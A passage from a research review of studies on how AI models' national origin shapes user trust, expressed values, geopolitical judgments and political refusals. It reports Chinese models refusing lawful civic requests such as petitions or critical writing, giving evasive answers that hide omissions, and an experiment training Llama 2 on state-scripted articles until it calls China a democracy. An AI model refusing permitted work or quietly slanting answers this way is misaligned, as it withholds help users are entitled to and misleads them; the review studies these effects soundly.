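The memory check may have affected the comparison, because dropping people after they have seen a label weakens the guarantee that the two groups are alike. The message counts imply that about 181 people remained under the American label and 222 under the Chinese one. If the original 443 participants were split evenly, almost all the people who failed the check had seen the American label. Perhaps an American AI company is so ordinary that people easily forget its nationality. The groups may also have been uneven from the start by chance.

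The excluded participants, who could not remember the model's country a few minutes after reading about it, were unlikely to judge its answers by that country. The same is probably true of many people who use AI inside another product, so the label may affect a typical user even less than it affected the 403 people who remembered it.

Other features of the experiment could make the effect look smaller than it would be in practice. DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI were new names, so the Chinese model had none of DeepSeek's history of bans and warnings about data. Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. Someone debating Taiwan or trade with a Chinese model would have an obvious reason to suspect it of favoring China, and Liu and colleagues expect that the label might matter more there. Even for surveillance, participants' own ratings give only moderate evidence of no effect, although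 the views expressed in their messages give stronger evidence.

The chatbot was polite throughout and argued in the style of an American model. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the label, but it cannot show how Americans would respond to a model developed in China, with its own habits and evasions. The participants were also better educated than the general population, with 53% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 37%.

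### Label experiments with other questions and other publics

Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, found that the country label did matter in Singapore. They showed 139 frequent social media users four posts about health, two of them false. Participants then saw one of the false posts again with a red warning that an AI model had judged it fake. The warning named the United States as the model's country for some participants and China for others. Belief in the post fell from 4.32 to 1.54 on a five-point scale. The two labels differed by about 0.32 points in how much they reduced belief, and how credible participants found the fact-checker accounted for roughly half of that difference. Chua and Han don't report averages for the two groups, but their discussion contrasts American openness with Chinese regulation, which suggests that the American label reduced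 belief more.

This result may be compatible with the American one, although the two seem to conflict. The gap between the labels in Singapore was about a ninth of the total fall in belief. Liu and colleagues could rule out only gaps of about half the total shift or more, so a label effect as small as the one in Singapore could have gone undetected in their equivalence test.

The tasks also differed in whether the AI gave reasons, which probably matters. The fact-checker gave only a verdict, so people had little to judge except its source, much like consumers who learn nothing about a product except its country. GPT-4o gave reasons, and people could answer them. A country label may therefore have more influence on short verdicts, ratings and recommendations than on long conversations. Chua and Han's sample was small, and they recruited partly through participants' own contacts. Participants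 may also have guessed which answer the researchers expected when they saw the same post again with a red triangle.

Another set of experiments suggests that the label's effect depends on the topic. *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Consumer Behaviour*, describes four studies in which people were more willing to use AI-generated content from a domestic system than from a foreign one when the content was about their own country, but had no preference when it was about a foreign country. The paper attributes this to a belief that a domestic system handles domestic matters better. Liu and colleagues may have missed this effect on trust in competence because they asked about the model's competence in general. A Kenyan who trusts a Chinese model to write code might still prefer a Kenyan one for questions about Kenyan land law.

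People also react to national rivalry when they judge AI policy. In *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a 2025 conference poster, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology, either AI or electric vehicles. They varied who owned the technology and how advanced it was. Higher ratings mean more support for encouraging its use.

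| Owner of the technology | Average sophistication | Most advanced |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A friendly country | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| A competitor | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Foreign ownership lowered support by an estimated 0.58 points, or about half a standard deviation. That is roughly twice the effect of the Chinese label on trust in the American debate experiment. People were least supportive of advanced technology from a competitor, which is how many Americans would describe a leading Chinese model. This was a pilot with 199 people spread over many combinations, so the smaller differences are only suggestive. The planned study would include 2,200 people each in the United States and China. The question was also about public policy, and someone can want the government to restrict Chinese AI and still use a Chinese coding assistant at work because it is cheap.

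Cheng (2026), in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, comes closest to testing the neutralising claim. In one experiment, he labelled the same model as coming from the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. In another, messages presenting technology as a national threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system. Cheng concludes that people judge AI by the geopolitical identity it represents as well as by what it can do. His seminar abstract gives no effect sizes and no separate result for the open-source label. That result would show whether people judge a model more like a neutral tool when it seems to belong to no country.

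### Whether use wears the label away

If familiarity makes origin irrelevant, the effect of a label should shrink as people spend more time with a model. Liu and colleagues measured trust only before the debate, so their experiment cannot show whether three rounds of conversation narrowed the gap in trust. Participants rated the two models about equally objective afterwards, possibly because talking to the "Chinese" model reassured them. But they did not rate its objectivity beforehand, and objectivity is different from goodwill.

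In Singapore, Chua and Han found no significant difference in the label's effect between people with high and low AI literacy, but their sample was too small to settle the question. Knowing how AI works is also different from having used one particular model for a year.

*The Domestic AI Advantage* offers better evidence that a foreign company can reduce the effect. The preference for domestic systems weakened when the foreign company made an effort to localise its system. This supports the idea that adaptation, such as the work on Uganda's Sunflower, can make a model seem less foreign. However, the finding is about whether people think a model suits them, not about what the model contains.

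A proper test would give people the same model under different country labels for several months and measure their trust regularly. It would be hard to run because participants could discover the deception, as Rakuten's users did within a day.

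## Whose values models express

A country label can change what people expect of a model without changing its answers. To find out whose values the answers express, researchers often give a model a questionnaire that thousands of people have already completed and check whose answers the model's resemble.

### Comparing a model with survey respondents

The World Values Survey, which covers many countries, asks people how justifiable they find actions such as divorce or euthanasia, from 1 for never to 10 for always. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 asks people how well 36 statements describe them, from 1 to 5. One statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country". The statements cover six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

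Comparing raw ratings can mislead because some people give high numbers to everything. Researchers therefore standardise the ratings. They subtract each person's average from that person's ratings, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. A positive score means the person rated an item above their own average.

The table gives an invented example with two people, one model and three items. The standardised scores are in brackets.

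| Invented ratings of how justifiable each action is | American respondent | Chinese respondent | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 10 (1.41) | 4 (0.00) | 6 (1.39) |
| Corporal punishment | 4 (−0.71) | 5 (1.22) | 1 (−0.93) |
| Claiming benefits without a right to them | 4 (−0.71) | 3 (−1.22) | 2 (−0.46) |

The model's raw ratings are closer to the Chinese respondent's (7 points apart in total) than to the American's (9 points). But the model and the American both rate divorce far above the other two items, while the Chinese respondent rates corporal punishment highest.

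Cosine similarity compares these patterns. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. With standardised scores, it is the product of the two scores for each item, averaged across items. For the model and the American, the products are 1.96, 0.66 and 0.33, which average 0.98. For the model and the Chinese respondent, they are 0, −1.13 and 0.56, which average −0.19. So the model's pattern nearly matches the American's and has little in common with the Chinese respondent's. Real similarities are much lower than 0.98, partly because people from the same country disagree with one another.

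### Chinese models that answer like Americans

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to ten American models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and ten Chinese ones, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and ERNIE. Each model took both surveys 20 times in each language, and the researchers averaged its answers. They also had answers to the moral foundations questionnaire from 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and to 19 World Values Survey questions about ethics from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

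All the models answered both the World Values Survey and the moral foundations questionnaire more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to Chinese respondents was 0.30 lower than to American ones. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American models, so the respondents' nationality mattered about ten times as much as the model's origin. On the moral foundations questionnaire, a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

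The researchers then tried to steer the models. Giving a model the World Values Survey in a respondent's own language raised its similarity to that respondent by about 0.04. Telling the model that it shared the respondent's nationality had about the same effect. Both effects were even smaller on the moral foundations questionnaire.

A few topics explain most of the gap. The models and the Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about care, which Chinese respondents rated only about average. The models and the Americans also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and wrongly claiming benefits as less justifiable. China's government requires models to embed socialist values, yet the Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

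The researchers dropped five models from the main analysis of the World Values Survey because each refused at least one question in all 20 attempts. Three were American (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) and two were Chinese (DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE 4.5). The figures of 0.30 and 0.03 therefore come from 15 models, and the excluded models may be those whose developers were most cautious about moral questions. When the researchers assigned the models a nationality, they had to drop only three (GPT-4, DeepSeek-V2 and another Chinese model, Yi-34B), and the models still leaned towards American answers. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the study is better evidence about models up to 2025 than about current ones.

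The choice of questions is a more serious limit. The World Values Survey has 290 items, but some, including those on security and political regimes, had no answers from Chinese participants. The 19 that remained are mostly about private morality. A model could agree with Americans about divorce and still describe the Chinese Communist Party much as the Chinese government does.

On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Some resemblance to Americans therefore doesn't prove American influence. However, each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

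### Differences between models from different regions

Models' answers to direct questions about their opinions can change with small changes in wording, and few users ask such questions. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues therefore used a more natural task in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026). In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically prominent people, with prompts as simple as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive.

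The researchers tagged each person with the causes they were known to support or oppose, then compared the average ratings by region. Western models gave relatively positive ratings to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Models from Arab countries differed most from the others.

They also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. An earlier version of the paper, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), lists the people whose ratings differed most. Of these, the American models rated mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese models rated mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher. The two groups of models differed in both country and language, so this comparison cannot show how much of the gap in ratings came from the developer.

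A developer's market, as well as its country, may affect the values its models express. Buyl and colleagues found a division between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at users in China. This is consistent with foreign customers influencing a model's values, but a few models at a single date cannot show that foreign use caused the difference.

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether models reflect their makers' region by placing Chinese and Western models on the same map of Swiss politics. Swiss voters can use Smartvote, a 75-question survey, to find candidates who agree with them before elections. Barmettler used the answers of 184 National Council members from the six main parties to map the left and right, then placed 66 models from five countries on the map.

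All 66 models fell in a narrow area left of the parliament's centre, and their country of origin made no detectable difference. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another on 92.3% of the scale, on average, compared with 88.6% for politicians in the same party. Barmettler calls this a "diversity illusion", because a customer who chooses among many suppliers gets much the same politics from each.

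Barmettler also compared 12 pairs of older and newer models to see whether their politics had drifted over time. Six moved one way and six the other. This is one of the few direct checks on whether models' politics shift as they spread. It found no consistent shift, but with 12 pairs it could easily have missed a moderate one.

### Why the choice of test matters

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Haslett and colleagues compared models with people, so their results include values that every model shares. Buyl and colleagues compared models with one another. Before looking for regional patterns, they subtracted the average score for each tag, which removes anything all the models have in common. Their method can show whether Chinese models are more favourable to Beijing than American ones, but not whether both are more liberal than most Chinese people.

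The topics also differ. Smartvote's questions cover matters such as a Swiss minimum wage, on which neither the Chinese nor the American government has a position to defend. Buyl and colleagues included Hong Kong activists, about whom the Chinese government cares a great deal. Chinese and American models can therefore agree on the minimum wage and on divorce but disagree about people their governments regard as friends or enemies. Barmettler's result is good evidence that the models share an outlook on domestic policy, but weak evidence about anything closer to a home state's interests.

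The same model can look politically different when the format of the test changes. Barmettler also gave nine models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. Google's Gemini refused almost all the questions in the main test, leaving eight models. These models had agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but in the referendums most of them agreed more with centrist parties. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it voted.

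Some of this change may come from caution. Grok, from the American company xAI, voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and the French model Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. A model may support a principle such as equality but choose the status quo when a bill specifies the costs. Smartvote allowed four answers, while the referendums allowed only yes or no. This difference probably lowered agreement with every party, but Barmettler argues that it cannot explain why the closest party changed.

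Language mattered for some models and hardly at all for others. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 97.9% of the votes, while Mistral did so on only half. Smartvote was in German only, so a model like Mistral might have gotten a different result in French.

### How models judge disputes between countries

Questions about international affairs test more directly whether a model sides with its home state. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 historical events involving the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and each of the two countries' favoured version, then asked which version was correct. The models could also answer that both were equally correct or that neither was.

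For the 14 events between the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the American version 81% of the time. The Russian model GigaChat chose it 71% of the time, and also preferred the American version to the Soviet one in most events between those two countries. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose the American version 31% of the time and the Chinese version 21%, and most often answered that both were equally correct. None of these models strongly preferred the Chinese version. Each percentage comes from only about 42 answers, and the researchers used language models to help write some of the descriptions.

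Telling the models to be unbiased changed their answers little. But when the researchers told them to answer as a "Chinese patriot", all four chose the Chinese version at least 93% of the time. In Haslett and colleagues' surveys, telling a model that it is from China had barely changed its answers, probably because a Chinese national may hold any view on divorce, while a patriot has an obvious side in a dispute. A model's default leaning is therefore less important to concerns about propaganda if a user or a company can replace it with one sentence.

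The link between models and their home states was even weaker in a test based on United Nations votes. For *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT to vote as delegates on 5,602 General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2012. The two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, agreed with China's actual votes less often than chance would predict. The United States ranked 181st out of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. All four models agreed more with delegations from Latin America and from western and central Africa. This may reflect a habit of approving reasonable-sounding resolutions more than a foreign policy, since a model that tends to vote yes would probably end up near countries that usually vote with the majority.

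Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, borrowed a method from political science in which people rate the same policy when it is attributed to different sponsors. Four models rated a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks, each from 0 to 100, after reading that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported it. In some runs the models gave only a number, and in others they also gave a short reason.

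| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with a reason | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a reason | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a reason | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
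| DeepSeek, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with a reason | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

The American models gave identical policies lower scores when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, did not do so when it gave only a number. When it also had to give a reason, its score for the policy with Chinese support fell by 23 points, and its scores came to resemble the American models'. In their reasons, the models treated Western support as a sign of credibility, and Chinese or Russian support as a reason for concern about surveillance, data security or hidden motives.

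Some distrust may be reasonable, because the risks of a shared cybersecurity system depend on who runs it. But a civil servant who asks a model for a score will not learn how much the sponsor's name affected it. Chupilkin used two technical policies and ran each combination only ten times, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction. DeepSeek was the only Chinese model tested, so the results may not hold for Qwen or Kimi.

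Political judgments can also enter tasks that seem unrelated to politics. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (*We're Cooked!*, 2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming a language. The models rarely refused. When they switched out of English, nearly all of them chose Russian most often, and no model defaulted to the language of its maker's country. The four Chinese models made very similar choices, but GPT-5's choices were closer to theirs than to those of the other American models.

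### How leanings enter a model

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text their models learned from, so researchers have to infer the causes of these leanings. Haslett and colleagues suggest several causes for the lean towards American answers. About half the text on the web is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. And developers everywhere use similar post-training methods, which reward models for being helpful, honest and harmless. Avoiding harm is close to the concern for care that American respondents rated highly.

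Governments can affect training text as well. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training data, for long passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A developer who excluded official Chinese sites would therefore still collect most of the matching documents.

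To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model that had seen little Chinese. After 6,400 scripted articles, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model said that China was an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied this and called China a democratic country, while a version trained on ordinary Chinese web text still called it an autocracy.

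Companies do not train models in quite this way, so Waight and colleagues also looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and showed the pairs to nine people who did not know which was which. The raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When another model judged the pairs, the gap was wider for larger models, with the Chinese answer rated more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 73% for GPT-3.5.

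Finally, they tested languages from 37 countries, each spoken mostly in one country. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favourably about the government in the local language than in English. Countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that state media caused the pattern, but the experiment with Llama makes that explanation more plausible. An American model may therefore be more sympathetic to Beijing in Chinese than in English, even though Beijing has no legal power over its developer.

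Training a model on English text does not fully protect it from the influence of state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that Russia's English-language state media covers international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly covers Ukraine. Such a model may therefore be exposed to the Russian government's account of many subjects on which the Ukrainian government has published nothing.

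Some developers try to remove state propaganda from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites listed as disinformation sources and filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web text gives a false picture of what people think. That is a good reason to filter, but the developers still had to decide which topics the Russian state had distorted. Leaving the data unfiltered would also have been a political choice, because the state's version would have dominated.

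Post-training can add its own leanings. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared published versions of seven open-weight models from before and after post-training. They wrote short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and varied the countries involved. They measured how likely each model was to call each country's conduct more justified. They also swapped the countries' roles, so a model could not seem to favour China merely because China was always the victim.

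Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. The seventh, Zhipu's GLM, behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already had some post-training. After post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1, and the American and French models had moved against China. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from their maker's nationality. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China. Of the four Chinese models, only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

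Qwen also showed a preference among imaginary countries, favouring one called Zhaodong most and one called Bretherland least, so it was reacting partly to how the names sounded. An instruction to answer neutrally weakened its preference for China but did not remove it. The preference was also much weaker when Qwen could explain its reasoning before choosing.

The evidence on prompt language is mixed. Mistral, the French model, favoured France only when the prompt was in French, but Bladon and Bent had no other French model for comparison. Questions in Chinese moved five of the seven models towards China, which could easily have been chance. The models were small, and the test left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, where the Chinese government's positions are strongest. Seven companies are too few to establish a general rule about nationality, and outsiders can't tell whether a company intended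 the change or caused it by training for something else.

Bladon and Bent's title blames people rather than data, but their results do not contradict Waight and colleagues'. A model can learn Beijing's way of describing the Communist Party from Chinese web text and still have no general preference for China in a dispute over airspace. Bladon and Bent also accept that the models may have had preferences before post-training that a multiple-choice question did not reveal. In the Llama experiment, the effect of the Chinese articles remained after the researchers gave the model ordinary English-language post-training. A foreign company that adapts Qwen can use its own post-training to try to change the leanings from Alibaba's, but some leanings may come from text that many developers use.

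### Whether a shared outlook is neutral

Models from different countries seem to share a moderately liberal outlook on private morality and domestic policy. A Swiss user who switches from an American model to a Chinese one will probably get similar advice about the minimum wage. This agreement could be called neutral in the sense that it does not favour any supplier's country, but it only shows that the developers have produced similar results. Barmettler's models were well to the left of the average Swiss member of parliament on the questionnaire, and all the models in Haslett and colleagues' study were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. A Chinese parent who thinks corporal punishment is sometimes justified would not find either country's models neutral about it.

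Haslett and colleagues suggest that the shared outlook may reflect American influence, and that AI may become a new way of exporting American liberal norms, including through models built by Chinese companies. If so, Chinese companies that sell their models abroad would spread some values that their own government does not want to promote.

Calling the models' values "American" may be too strong, though. The study compared models with people from only two countries, so a model that answered like a Dane or a Canadian might also have looked American next to the Chinese respondents. Many Americans also disagree with the models about homosexuality or casual sex. A liberal answer about divorce doesn't make a model an instrument of the US government either. In the UN test, Gemini was further from the United States than from most other countries. The American models' distrust of China and Russia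 in Chupilkin's experiment matches American foreign policy more closely, but the models treated the EU about as well as the United States.

Others see models as tools of their home states. CPD Blog's *AI's Country-of-Origin Effect* asked ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek why America supports Ukraine, and concluded that "AIs are thus an extension of state power". The evidence is thin because it consists of one answer from each model to one question. DeepSeek described American support as a way to weaken a rival without risking American soldiers, but it also cited Russian war crimes and energy blackmail. Those criticisms would be surprising from a tool of the Chinese state, since Russia is China's partner.

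Buyl and colleagues reject the search for a neutral model. They cite philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who argued that ideological neutrality is a confused idea and may be harmful. They also cite Chantal Mouffe, who thinks a healthy democracy needs openly competing views instead of a single supposedly impartial one. According to Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators, Say Scientists*, they conclude that regulators should require companies to be open about design choices that affect a model's ideology.

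Mouffe's approach depends on models that really differ, but Barmettler found that models differed little on Swiss questions. A choice of foreign suppliers may therefore not provide competing views, and a country that wants them may have to pay for models with other values.

A government that gives up on finding a neutral model can still test for fairness by checking whether a model treats like cases alike, for instance by changing only the country that supports a policy or only the language of the question. Liberal and conservative models can both pass such a check, so it does not require agreement on where the political centre is. The check needs more than one answer format, since DeepSeek would have passed Chupilkin's test if it had only had to give a number.

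## What models refuse or frame in line with their home state

Chinese and American models differ most on subjects that matter to one of their governments, and Chinese law limits what an AI service may produce on some of those subjects.

### What Chinese and American rules require

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Other parts, such as those on discrimination and privacy, resemble European rules. The ban on harming the nation's image is vague, so a company can't easily tell whether a truthful answer about a protest breaks the rule, and it has a reason to refuse more than the government may want.

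A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and an official filing. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed the filing in 2024. They also describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the internet regulator had companies improve how they block politically sensitive content.

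These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Foreign services offered there must comply too, and the authorities can take technical measures against those that don't. Companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. The rules therefore don't require DeepSeek to censor an answer for someone in Nairobi, but that person may get a censored answer anyway. When a company corrects a model through further training, it changes the model's weights, and foreign customers get the change unless the company keeps a separate version for them. Some companies may keep separate versions, since Buyl and colleagues found differences between Chinese models aimed at users in China and those aimed at users abroad.

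The American rule, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, governs only what federal agencies buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires the language models they buy to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The models must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

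The order is itself slanted. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists critical race theory and "transgenderism", and it gives no example of conservative bias. Some of its complaints would be valid whatever one's politics, such as one about an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. It does not ask models to defend the United States or its government.

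In December 2025, the White House budget office sent agencies instructions titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objects that the instructions let suppliers evaluate their own models and do little about existing contracts. If she is right, the order may change few models.

A user in Lagos has no rights or duties under the order, but a company that adjusted its main model to win federal contracts would still change the answers that user gets. A Chinese company would do the same by correcting its model for regulators.

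In March 2026 the US General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, drafted a contract clause that would have required contractors to "use only American AI Systems". Companies objected to its ban on foreign components, which extended to open-source data and research, and the agency published a new draft on 17 June (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). Contractors would instead have to "maximize" their use of models from American companies free of foreign control (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). The clause also covers the "Unbiased AI Principles", so contractors would have to satisfy the government about both a model's neutrality and its national origin.

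### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times per model. The questions came from events that the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

| Model | Year tested | Share of questions refused in Chinese |
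|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

The two groups don't overlap, so leaving out any single model would not close the gap. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers when they did answer. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That error could come from gaps in censored training text as easily as from a deliberate choice.

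Other answers were fluent but evasive. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model answered that the government manages the internet according to law, without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A reader unfamiliar with the subject would have no reason to think the answer was incomplete.

Pan and Xu tested two explanations for the gap other than government rules. All the models refused more in Chinese than in English, but for each model this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese training text alone doesn't explain the gap. The gap was also much narrower on 30 less sensitive topics. If Chinese companies simply built weaker or more cautious products, their models should refuse harmless questions too.

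ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM also came from an academic group that may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish a cause. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the refusal rates reflect that period more than what customers encounter today.

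The models sometimes refused questions that were not about politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, a refusal that a tourist would probably have taken for a malfunction. Pan and Xu think the reason may be that rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

A larger audit of DeepSeek from the same period shows how much the result depends on what counts as censorship. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. They ran the test in February and March 2025. Only 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, the model's written reasoning mentioned the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Together these make up 13% of the topics,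 below the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek. The two studies used different questions, and Pan and Xu also counted short stock apologies as refusals.

The 72 evasive answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the riot at the US Capitol and the killing of George Floyd, produced an error or an evasive answer. Qiu and colleagues also compared the answers with what another DeepSeek model wrote from the same reasoning. The real answers often left out words such as "transparency" and "objective". On broad topics, they made more use of "innovation" and other words common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Counting words is a crude test, since companies everywhere also use "innovation" often.

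### Identical requests about different countries

A model that refuses many political requests may just be cautious. To distinguish caution from loyalty to a particular state, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same requests and changed only the place.

The theory they tested comes from research on Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that censors left up a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together to act. Rulers learn from criticism what is going wrong, while a protest that looks likely to be large draws in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. If a model has taken on the same priorities, it should be most restrictive about organising in China and less so about opinions or other countries.

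The researchers wrote 216 political requests in which an ordinary citizen wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. The requests covered 18 subjects, such as a minimum wage policy or rules on online speech. Half were for help organising other people, for example for a petition, strike or public meeting, and half were for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request came in three versions, one set in Chinese cities, one in cities in a foreign democracy and one in invented towns. The table gives the share of English requests that the models explicitly refused.

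| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused requests about China at more than three times the rate for the foreign democracies. They treated invented towns about the same as foreign cities, so they were reacting to China and not to place names in general. Kimi gave a practical plan when asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the same request named Chinese cities.

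Chinese models refused about a quarter of the requests set in foreign democracies, while American models refused none. Some of these refusals therefore affect people whose politics have nothing to do with China.

Organising mattered more than opinion. The next table covers the Chinese models and averages over the three kinds of place.

| What the user wanted | In support of the government | Against the government |
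|---|---|---|
| Research or writing alone | 23.6% refused | 41.7% refused |
| Organising other people | 53.7% refused | 65.7% refused |

The models refused more often when a citizen wanted to rally people in favour of a government policy than when one wanted to write against it. King, Pan and Roberts's theory predicts this, but it is hard to explain if the models were only protecting the government from criticism. Part of the effect may be a general tendency to refuse help with organising, since the Chinese models were also less likely to help arrange apolitical events such as a charity book drive. But that difference was only 8 points, compared with 27 for the political requests.

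The models were less selective than the censors in the theory. They refused 42% of the requests to write something critical, although such writing does not organise anyone. Liu, Yu and colleagues then asked the models how far each of the same items involved collective action. Three of the four models always answered, and 95% of the time they correctly recognised that criticism did not mobilise anyone, so they had refused to write criticism even though they could tell it apart from mobilisation.

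The researchers think this may be because a company risks punishment if it allows too much but risks little if it blocks too much. Safety training on other dangerous subjects may also have made the models more likely to refuse, and the training text may have contributed. The experiment cannot distinguish these causes. It also cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because the companies differ in many ways besides their government.

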